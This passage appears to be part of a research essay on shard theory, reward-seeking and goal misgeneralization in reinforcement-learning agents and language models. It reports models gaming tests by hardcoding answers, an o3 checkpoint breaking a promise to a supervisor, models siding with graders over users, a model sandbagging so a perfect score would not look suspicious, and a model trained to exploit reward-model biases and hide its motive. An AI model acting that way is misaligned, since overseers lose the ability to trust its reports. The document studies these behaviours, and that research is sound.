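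Pope and Turner also acknowledge a result about the *sunk cost effect* that seems to contradict the theory. This effect is the tendency to stay with something because of the effort already spent on it. At first sight, shard theory explains it easily, since animals often get food by finishing what they started, and reward should strengthen the habit of carrying on.

Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, in *Sunk Cost* (2012), trained four pigeons to peck a green key 30 times for food. Partway through, each bird could return to the green key and finish, or switch to a red key that always gave food after 10 pecks. Birds that had not yet pecked green chose red. After 15 pecks on green, they went back to it 89% of the time, although they needed 15 more pecks there and only 10 on red. In a later experiment, four other pigeons showed the same pattern. Another four had a random number of pecks left on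 green, unrelated to how many they had already made. These birds strongly preferred red, regardless of how many times they had pecked green.

If pigeons had a general habit of finishing what they started, at least some of this last group should have returned to green, where they too had earned food by finishing. A defender of shard theory can reply that the habit is more specific. In the other groups, each peck on green left fewer to make, so the birds could learn that being far along meant food was near. The last group could not learn this, because their progress did not indicate how near food was. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* gives this reply some support. In one of its experiments, pigeons clearly showed the effect after training in which pecking the color linked to the key that required more work brought longer access to food.

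The reply still doesn't explain why the birds in the other groups kept going back to green, even though red never took more pecks. After 10 pecks on green, the first four birds chose red 29% of the time, so they had many chances to learn that red gave food sooner. Pattison and colleagues suggest that pigeons may treat the pecks they have made as a possession they don't want to lose, which differs from a learned habit of finishing.

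We could test the defender's claim by moving the dock while the warehouse robot is halfway across the floor with a parcel and can see the new location. If the defender is right, the robot should tend to continue to the old dock if every meter it traveled in training brought it closer to reward. It should turn around if the simulation had often moved the dock during a delivery.

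## Would the agent want reward itself?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning won't lead an agent to value its reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He holds this even though nothing tracks reward more closely than the signal, which would seem to make it the best candidate if agents come to value whatever regularly accompanied reward. But he expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary values about reward, as he thinks some people do.

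### Turner's argument

Turner describes someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to eating the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Someone who kept choosing pizza because "this will activate my reward circuitry" would gradually come to want reward, but most people at a pizza shop are thinking about pizza and friends.

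In the same way, training mostly strengthens the rubbish-collecting robot's computations about rubbish. By the time it learns what its trainer's button does, it already cares about rubbish. If it is clever enough, it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. Turner expects it to avoid the button for the same reason many people avoid cocaine. But a robot that hit the button by accident early on would learn to hit it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what it does.

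Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs hold only if the agent explores everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He adds that if the proofs applied to people, everyone would become a drug addict.

In a footnote to the essay, he says he thinks most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. This complicates his argument because the choice resembles the one he uses to identify a reward optimizer. But he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, so the human evidence could favor either side.

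In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience without planning ahead. He later said that although his analysis was limited to these methods, its lesson applies more widely, except to systems that get most of their ability from explicitly searching for the highest reward.

### Does varied training select for reward-seeking?

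Chan accepts that agents don't always pursue reward, but he expects training to push sophisticated agents toward it. The warehouse robot could score well by caring about a yellow lamp, because the lamp was always where the reward was. If its developers also train it in kitchens, ports and hospitals, the lamp no longer reliably marks the reward. Each new kind of task makes more of these correlates unreliable, and agents that pursue them score worse than agents that pursue some representation of the reward.

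Turner answers that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. Varied training may eliminate the lamp as a goal, but the goal of doing the assigned task would survive, provided the developers reward only tasks done properly. Chan's argument is therefore strongest where the grading is flawed. If code can pass the tests without solving the problem, an agent that pursues reward will outscore one that pursues solutions.

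Training can also only select among things the agent does. Turner observes that wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, yet evolution has produced none. Similarly, a glitch in a video game might give a million points for an exact sequence of 300 actions. An agent that never happens to perform the sequence will never learn to use it, however much reward it would bring.

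Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that programmers don't want agents that chase reward and will change the training if they see one. Chan replied that the programmers would then be selecting on a second measure, which an agent might also learn to satisfy. Turner thought this selection would be weak, because choosing the best of a dozen training runs gives far less control over the result than the updates within a run do.

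The two sides disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Chan called reward-seeking quite likely by default but "nowhere near inevitable". Turner estimated a 2–5% chance that agents end up driven mainly by something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they give reward at least some weight for its own sake.

### Agents that learn to track reward

The writer Gwern argues that the claim fails even when limited to model-free methods, because a model-free method can produce a network that does its own learning. He describes a machine with two levers, only one of which pays. An experimenter trains a simple network with no inputs until it always pulls the left lever. The experimenter then ends the training and moves the payout to the right lever, but the network keeps pulling the left one forever.

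Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its recent rewards as input, and the payout sometimes moves from one lever to the other during training. When the payout moves after training, this network pulls the old lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and switches to the other. Its weights are frozen, so the switch doesn't come from a policy-gradient update but from a procedure the network has learned for finding the lever that pays.

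Gwern's example is a good reply to anyone who infers what a trained network will pursue from the update rule alone. But it doesn't show a network preferring reward to its task, because getting reward is the task in this game. The network can track its reward only because the experimenter gives it the reward as an input, which policy-gradient training doesn't require.

Gwern extends the argument to people and to language models trained on human text. He says both can plan, so both will optimize reward if they are smart and knowledgeable enough. One commenter replied that a person can know all about reward and still refuse to leave his family for a machine that simulates a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Another suggested that people do optimize reward, but badly, and that the thought of an abandoned family is vivid enough to outweigh everything the machine offers. It is hard to imagine a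 choice that wouldn't count as optimizing reward by that standard.

Agents that plan may not aim at reward either. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and judges most of the resulting positions with a learned estimate of who will win. Its search reaches the actual end of the game only when the game is nearly over. Such an agent pursues whatever has a high estimated value. In familiar situations the estimate will be close to reward, but in new ones it can be wrong.

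Dreamer, a family of algorithms that trains one network to model the world, another to estimate value and a third to act, became a test case in this dispute. Turner had studied a network trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, and it reached the cheese in only 69% of its test mazes. A LessWrong commenter predicted that Dreamer would do better because it behaves more like a true reward maximizer, and offered even odds that it would get the cheese more than 90% of the time. Turner said a rate above 90% would somewhat surprise him and one above 99% would surprise him very much. He later said he had been too busy to take up the bet.

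Neither result would have settled whether the agent wants reward. In training, cheese and reward always came together, so an agent that found the cheese every time might value cheese rather than reward. To find out, an experimenter would have to let the agent learn that reward now came from somewhere else, and see whether it stopped seeking the cheese.

### Reward hacking

Language models often cheat on coding tasks, and readers asked Turner whether this refuted his original claim. In his later essay, he answers that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In *specification gaming*, the agent finds an unintended way to earn a high score, for example by writing the expected test answers into its program. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner says his claim was only about reward optimization,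 and that nearly all the observed cheating is specification gaming.

Shard theory can explain specification gaming. If writing in the answers earned reward when a test was hard, training would strengthen that habit in similar situations, even if the model had no concept of reward. We often can't tell from a model's written reasoning whether this happened. Turner points out that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating what people write about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

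Turner cites as evidence for his view an experiment in which Anthropic led its model Claude in stages toward altering its own reward function. Claude altered it in 8 of 33,000 trials. This suggests that tampering was rare in that model, but an agent could want reward badly and still not tamper. Turner acknowledges that nobody had a reliable test for that kind of agent.

He has also abandoned one of his 2022 arguments, that an agent would form other values before it learned what reward was. A language model learns about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Models may also have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and act it out.

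Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. To disprove this, a system would have to choose reward without the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal. The second condition makes the prediction harder to disprove than his own definition requires, because an agent that always took the reward but never tried to influence the reward signal would be a reward optimizer without disproving the prediction.

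### Do language models side with the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to the missing test. They changed what a model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, and measured how its behavior changed. To implant a belief, they trained the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy of the model learned, for instance, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. They then calculated

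$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, here double quotation marks. In the first term the grader $G$ wants the feature and the developer $D$ doesn't, and in the second their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two preferences have to conflict because a model that knew only the grader's taste might assume that everyone else shared it.

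Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

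The 9% is the more informative of the late checkpoint's two figures. In that condition, the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, but it usually kept its promise. It therefore chose what it thought the grader would reward over completing the task. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, though a model that cared about honesty would do the same.

In one less ambiguous transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as a clear example. On their tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints targeted the grader in 39–42% of final actions. That is well below Turner's 70%, although the tests weren't designed around his criteria.

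These results count against Turner's expectation that reward would remain a minor concern. They are less of a problem for shard theory, because the model was responding to its concept of a grader, and shard theory expects most shards to be about things in the world model. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context. For instance, a model might try to please the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when it writes code.

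Specification gaming and reward-seeking can also occur together. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the unmodified one. Models that discover such hacks can also misbehave on unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tries to reproduce this result with open models.

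The method can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that simply wanted the highest score would have submitted the correct answers. But a model that wanted a high score and expected to lose everything if caught might well submit a worse solution, and so might a model protecting some other goal.

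### A model built to please reward models

Researchers have also deliberately trained a model to seek reward. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), an Anthropic-led team trained a version of Claude Haiku to exploit flaws in *reward models*, networks that score answers in place of human raters. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure and repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

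Both teams first trained their model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The original team then used examples and reinforcement learning to make the model act on these biases and hide that it was doing so. For Llama, Sheshadri and colleagues used *direct preference optimization*, which shifts a model toward the better of two answers. They counted an answer as better if it exploited more of the biases. They then trained the model to conceal its motive when questioned.

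The second stage left out five biases. Llama's earlier training text described them, but no later example trained it to act on them. After training, it exploited these five more often as well. Separate habits, such as adding chocolate, wouldn't have spread this way, so the model seems to have learned something more general, roughly "do what reward models like". One internal feature also became active when the model applied several quite different biases, such as recommending films and adding needless decimal places.

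The generalization had limits. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the five biases less than before. They also tested biases first introduced to the models in a news article. The original Haiku model followed a preference more readily when the article attributed it to a reward model than to another source, such as a mathematician, and this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama, the increase was small and may have been due to chance.

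Sheshadri and colleagues generated the better answers by instructing the model to maximize its score, so their result doesn't test Turner's prediction, which excludes systems trained on demonstrations of reward-seeking. But it does show that a network can acquire a fairly general motive to please whatever scores it. Turner had guessed that such a motive would be easy to instill.

### What each answer implies about the agent's values

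An agent that mainly wanted reward would have one motive, which people could easily name and trace to the scoring process. No human has that motive in that form. A student may care far too much about marks, but she usually wants them to impress someone or help her get a job, and wouldn't be content with a high number in a file that nobody opens.

Even so, people might not notice the motive. Four teams tried to work out what the original hidden-objectives model was pursuing, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all of them succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Even if people knew the motive, they could predict little about what the agent does when nothing is scoring it, because its target is then undefined.

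If the agent seeks reward only as a means, we can learn almost nothing about its values from its pursuit of high scores. It might be protecting a desire for tidy shelves or a plan to make paperclips, and in either case it has no reason to keep satisfying graders once they can no longer affect it.

A third possibility is that the agent wants reward alongside many other things, and mostly when it sees signs of a grader. This fits both shard theory and the o3 results so far. A warehouse robot like this might carry parcels carefully because it values getting them to the dock, then falsify the delivery log because it has learned that the grader reads it.

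## What did agents trained on CoinRun learn to pursue?

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels. The best-known case of an agent competently pursuing the wrong thing comes from this game, and researchers can rearrange its parts one at a time to find out what the agent is pursuing. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact.

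### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first reported the moved-coin experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the Langosco paper on goal misgeneralization. They used proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method with a critic, to train an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles, though it sometimes hit the coin by accident.

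Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. The larger this share, the less often the agent ran past the coin in the test. One reader of their chart estimated that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often, perhaps because looking for a coin is harder than running right.

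A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* found that an agent learned to go for coins anywhere in the level even when its training coins were placed randomly within only the rightmost 20%. *CoinRun videos* shows randomly selected recordings of the agent that had only ever found coins at the end of the level. In them, the agent dodges monsters, heads for the end without picking up the coin, and earns nothing when time runs out.

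It is hard to say how often an agent ignores the coin, because a character running right will bump into many coins by chance. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* (2023), and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. They compared it with a policy that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, which got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's lead of less than four percentage points could come entirely from its skill at avoiding hazards.

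Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested agents with the coin in its usual place. Pressing keys at random earned 3.28 out of a possible 10 points per level. Trained agents earned 5.72 when they chose each action with the probability their network gave it. The same agents earned 3.57 when they always took the most probable action, a score Keshari couldn't distinguish from random play. These agents had only 8 million steps of training, so their policies were less settled than those in the moved-coin experiment. Still, the result shows that what an agent appears to pursue can depend on how the experimenter turns its probabilities into actions.

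Armstrong and colleagues also got an agent to seek the coin without giving it any reward on the new levels. Their algorithm produced two reward functions that fit the training levels, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person could then pick the coin function by comparing two images. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

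Another approach is to change which levels the agent trains on. If the coin is away from the end in only a few levels, an agent that ignores it there loses very little reward on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes making those levels matter by minimizing the agent's largest expected *regret*, the gap between what it earned on a level and what the best policy would have earned. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy that the proof describes. Neither method can help if the coin is at the end of every possible training level, because an agent that just runs right would have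 no regret.

### What the network detects and values

An agent that runs past a coin may still detect it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network they had trained on ordinary CoinRun until it failed only about 1 level in 200. They found features in a middle layer that respond to coins, saws, enemies and walls, and measured how these features affected the critic's estimate of success. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin.

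Hilton and colleagues then edited the network's weights by hand to make it blind to saws. The share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its failures from other causes barely changed. The agent's reactions to different hazards were therefore at least partly separate, as we would expect from shard theory. But when the saws were invisible, the unedited network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had another way of detecting saws.

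Since this network's critic seemed to value coins, we might expect the agent to seek them. The team behind the moved-coin experiment tried it on their test levels, and it ran past the coin just as their own agent had. (Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may have affected the result.)

In the later version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues tested what affected the value estimates of their own agent's critic, using 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This is compatible with the jump that Hilton's team saw, because the two groups studied different networks and the false coin was next to a wall, so the critic in Hilton's study may have been responding to the false coin and the wall together.

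Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found even less evidence that the agent had learned to pursue the coin. They let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent for help when it was unsure what to do. The CoinRun agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met a coin partway through the level.

They then trained two more policies, on the test levels themselves, to decide when the agent should ask for help. One took the game image as input and asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the output of the agent's second-to-last layer. It asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, apparently in response to ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

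This goes further than the evidence, because information about the coin might have been present but hard to extract. A middle layer could also detect the coin, as in Hilton's network, without affecting later layers. Such an agent would detect coins but have no coin-shard, because detecting them wouldn't change its behavior.

### "Go right", "reach the wall" or a bundle of habits?

Koch and colleagues first described the agent's aim as reaching the far right end of the level. For the later version, they made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to be at the wall should have stayed there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right through it. The policy therefore favored moving right, although the critic assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

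The policy might also have no single aim and just be a set of habits, such as running right on flat ground, jumping at ledges and holding back when an enemy is close. In an ordinary level, all these candidates lead to the coin. The table shows where they differ. The last column covers a hypothetical test with levels that run from right to left.

| Candidate | Coin moved | End wall permeable | Level runs right to left |
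|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes left to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes left to the wall |
| Go right | Runs past the coin | Passes through | Pushes against the right-hand edge |
| Bundle of habits | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |
| What the agent did | Usually ran past the coin | Passed through, 114 of 114 times | Not tested |

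These tests count against the first two candidates as descriptions of the policy, but we can't tell from behavior alone which of the last two is right, because for anything the agent does, we can propose a set of habits that would produce it. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the agent stays to the left of some monsters and never gets past them. The agent might have a habit of avoiding monsters that outweighs a habit of going right, or it might equally have the single aim of going right and have learned in training to avoid moves likely to end in death.

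An agent's behavior also doesn't always show whether it lacks a goal or lacks the ability to pursue it. An agent that stayed at the right-hand edge of a level running from right to left might not value reaching the far wall, or it might never have learned to jump leftward over a saw.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states the underlying problem, which is that when training doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, the agent may learn to pursue either.

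The formula that compares agents with devices also can't settle the matter. Langosco and colleagues applied it in their gridworld to a policy that always walked to where the goal used to be, and got a probability of 0.9999 that the policy was a goal-directed agent. For a policy that moved at random until it hit a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. But the comparison included only simple devices that reacted to the type of cell in front of them, so it couldn't have identified a policy as a richer bundle of habits.

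It would be better to read the policy directly, which is possible for very small agents. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In the training gridworld, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had learned a rule for that one layout, and tests confirmed that it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Getting stuck reflects a lack of ability as much as a wrong goal, so this agent is a less clear case of goal misgeneralization than the CoinRun one. CoinRun networks are also far too large to read this way.

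The CoinRun agent's aim is recognizable even without an exact description. Anyone who watches a few levels can see that the agent goes right, and can explain why once they know where the coin used to be. But the first description of its policy, reaching the end of the level, was wrong, and only a test with a permeable wall showed this. Going right is not especially human-like, and it does no harm in a game where only a coin is at stake.

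### Keys and chests

CoinRun has only one rewarded object, so it is poorly suited to testing whether an agent learns several values. Koch and colleagues also built a maze containing keys and locked chests. The agent picks up keys by touching them and uses one up to open each chest it touches. It earns reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, but the test reversed this ratio, so half the keys in the test were useless.

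The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests were still unopened. The paper doesn't report how often the agent did either.

Shard theory can explain why the agent values keys, although picking one up never earned it reward. In training, each key made a later reward more likely, so a good critic's estimates would have reinforced collecting keys. An agent that cared only about reward would have left the spare keys alone, since collecting them delayed opening chests. Koch and colleagues describe the agent's aim as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Valuing keys might be enough to explain both behaviors, because chests open on contact and an agent that wanted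 only keys would open some in passing, just as the CoinRun agent picks up coins.

The agent already owned the inventory keys, so a single goal of owning keys does less to explain why it chased them. A shard that responds to the sight of a key would produce this behavior, but so would a mistake about which parts of the screen belong to the maze.

### One wrong goal or several shards?

Shard theory has a reasonable explanation for the CoinRun result. Moving right was useful at nearly every step of training, whereas the coin was on screen only near the end and took up few pixels. Policy-gradient updates therefore had many more opportunities to strengthen moving right. But a researcher who expected the network to learn one simple goal would have predicted the same behavior. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to go right because this is a simple rule for choosing actions.

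If agents come to value many of the things that accompany reward, the agent should have valued the coin at least somewhat. The critic's estimates and the agent's narrow lead over the mindless policy give little evidence that it did. A defender of shard theory can reply that once running right reliably earned the reward, the agent had almost nothing left to learn from the coin. This is plausible, but it means that an agent may fail to value even the object that triggered every reward it received.

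The critic affects the agent only during training, so its preference for the wall doesn't count as a shard of the trained agent. Its disagreement with the policy is therefore not evidence that the trained agent has several shards. On the CoinRun results alone, one simple wrong rule explains the agent's behavior at least as well as a set of competing shards does. The keys-and-chests agent fits shard theory somewhat better, mainly because of the inventory keys.

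Offering an agent many different choices would be more informative than moving one coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects in mazes, then gave them 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. They used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. A single goal could explain this consistency, but several learned preferences that add up would also produce it, as the corner and cheese weights did in the toy example.

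Shard theorists once planned a test that would distinguish the possibilities better. They would place several things that had accompanied reward far apart, so that the agent had to go out of its way to reach each one, and then vary the distances. An agent that made long detours for both the coin and the end wall would have to value both. CoinRun's saws would allow another test. Experimenters could make some saws harmless, mark them clearly, and train the agent until it reliably ran through them whenever they blocked the only way forward. They could then put a harmless saw on the shorter of two routes to the right. If the agent took the longer route, a single aim of going right wouldn't explain its choice.

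## What did the maze-solving network learn to pursue?

In early 2023, Turner's team studied the kind of small agent Chan had suggested, one that finds cheese in mazes. It tests shard theory better than the CoinRun agent, which mostly ran past the coin, because the maze agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and toward the place where cheese used to be in others. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues conclude in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) that the agent pursues several goals and that the maze affects which one it follows.

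### The network and its mazes

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 *convolutional* layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that detects cheese in one place can detect it anywhere. At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions and for staying put. It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current image.

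The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. They contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. The agent always starts at the bottom left. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 mazes with the algorithm they used for CoinRun. They always put the cheese on a random free square in the top-right 5-by-5 region. Reaching it earned the agent 10 points and ended the episode. By the end of training, the agent reached the cheese nearly every time.

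In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. If it lies on the way to the top-right corner, we learn little from seeing the agent take it, so Turner's team focused on mazes with a *decision square*, a fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. In a sample of 5,239 such mazes, all with the cheese outside the region where it was placed during training, the agent got the cheese 71.4% of the time.

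When the agent ignored the cheese, it didn't always reach the top-right corner either. In one maze it settled far below that region. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first they dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later called dismissing them a mistake and said the agent's goals were richer than those two.

### What people predicted

Before publishing any results, the team invited outsiders to commit themselves to forecasts. TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked how the agent would behave and what the team would find inside it, and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. (TurnTrout is Turner's username.)

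Most respondents doubted that the network had a single objective. Three gave this a probability of 10% or less, but another gave it 80%. They were also skeptical that the team could steer the agent by editing its *activations*, the numbers a network computes on the way from picture to action. Five respondents estimated the probability that the team could easily direct the agent to a range of places, in at least three quarters of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of activations. Their estimates ranged from 1% to 40%.

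The team found a way to steer the agent by editing one activation out of 32,768, but the method works much better for some destinations than for others. For the largest mazes, Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would get the agent to the top left half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time, but he hadn't measured either rate.

Team members also recorded their own forecasts, some of which appear in their write-ups. Turner gave a 30% chance that his first idea for attracting the agent to the corner would work, and it did. He gave an 80% chance that a method for suppressing cheese-seeking would carry over to at least 7 of the 14 other maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. By his own judgment it worked on 13, though the result for one was ambiguous. He recorded no forecast for the single-activation edit because he was too eager to try it.

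These forecasts were about whether methods of editing a network would work, so they are weak evidence for or against shard theory. The one behavioral experiment Turner proposed before the project began was a better test. He expected the agent to be more likely to go for cheese that looked close in the picture, even if the route to it was no shorter.

### Which distances mattered

An agent that wants cheese and dislikes delay should measure distance in steps, so if the cheese is two squares away behind a wall and the only route takes thirty steps, the agent should treat it as thirty steps away. Shard theory suggests that straight-line distance might matter too, because reward strengthened moves toward cheese mostly when the cheese was nearby in the picture.

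The team used *logistic regression*, a standard method for estimating how several measurements together affect the chance of an event:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1d_1+b_2d_2+\dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent gets the cheese, each $d$ is a distance in the maze, and each $b$ is a coefficient fitted to the data. A negative coefficient means the agent is less likely to get the cheese as its corresponding distance grows, if the other distances stay the same.

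The first analysis found four distances that helped predict whether the agent would get the cheese. A regression using all four was correct in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would. According to one coefficient, the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the top-right region, which was the opposite of what the team had expected.

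A reader warned that even the sign of a coefficient can mislead when measurements are closely related, as they were here. The number of steps from fork to cheese and the straight-line distance had a correlation of 0.886. The team then ran the regression on thousands of random splits of the data and on many combinations of distances, looking for coefficients that kept their sign. Three of the four distances had coefficients that did, and a regression on these three alone was 82.4% accurate, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese" in the new sample. Mini and colleagues also fitted a regression on the three distances to 13 of the maze networks, including this one.

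| Distance | Coefficient in first analysis | Follow-up analysis | Sign across 13 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | Held up; accuracy fell to 75.9% without it | Negative in all 13 |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | −1.084 | Held up; accuracy fell to 81.9% without it | Negative in all 13 |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | Weak support; accuracy fell to 81.7% without it | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |
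| Fork to top-right region, straight line | +1.326 | Artifact; worse than guessing when used alone | Not included |

The cheese's distance from the corner had the clearest effect. In one maze, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese on the right-hand side, but in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese near the start. The team also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, and the agent became less likely to set off toward it.

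Turner had also predicted an effect of straight-line distance from fork to cheese, but this effect is much less certain. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out of the regression did not change its accuracy. The team ended up only weakly confident in the effect, and Turner said he wouldn't make it a headline result if he were rewriting the first account. Mini and colleagues nevertheless present it in the body of their paper as showing that nearby cheese activates the agent's pursuit of cheese. Results from the other networks give this conclusion little support.

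This uncertainty matters because the effect is also the team's best evidence against a simple utility function. They described one such function that might explain the other two effects. Suppose the agent gains value on every turn by being near the corner, gains a fixed amount for touching the cheese, doesn't know that touching it ends the episode, and cares less about later gains than earlier ones. This agent would be reluctant to go far for cheese, and more reluctant the farther the cheese was from the corner. The team doubted this model would predict the network's behavior in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

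The three distances also leave much of the agent's behavior unexplained. Predictions based on them make about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent picks its actions at random according to the network's probabilities.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. Positions in a grid correspond roughly to positions in the maze. The team looked at the grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels in which high values moved with it. Channel 55, for example, has values of about 0.6 at the cheese and negative values elsewhere.

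Activations that track the cheese's location don't necessarily affect what the agent does. To check whether these do, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in these 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels pass on only the cheese's location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls are very different.

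The experiment covered the decision squares of 200 mazes. Replacing the channels' activations with those from a second maze changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect choices mostly by indicating where the cheese is, but they also carry some other information.

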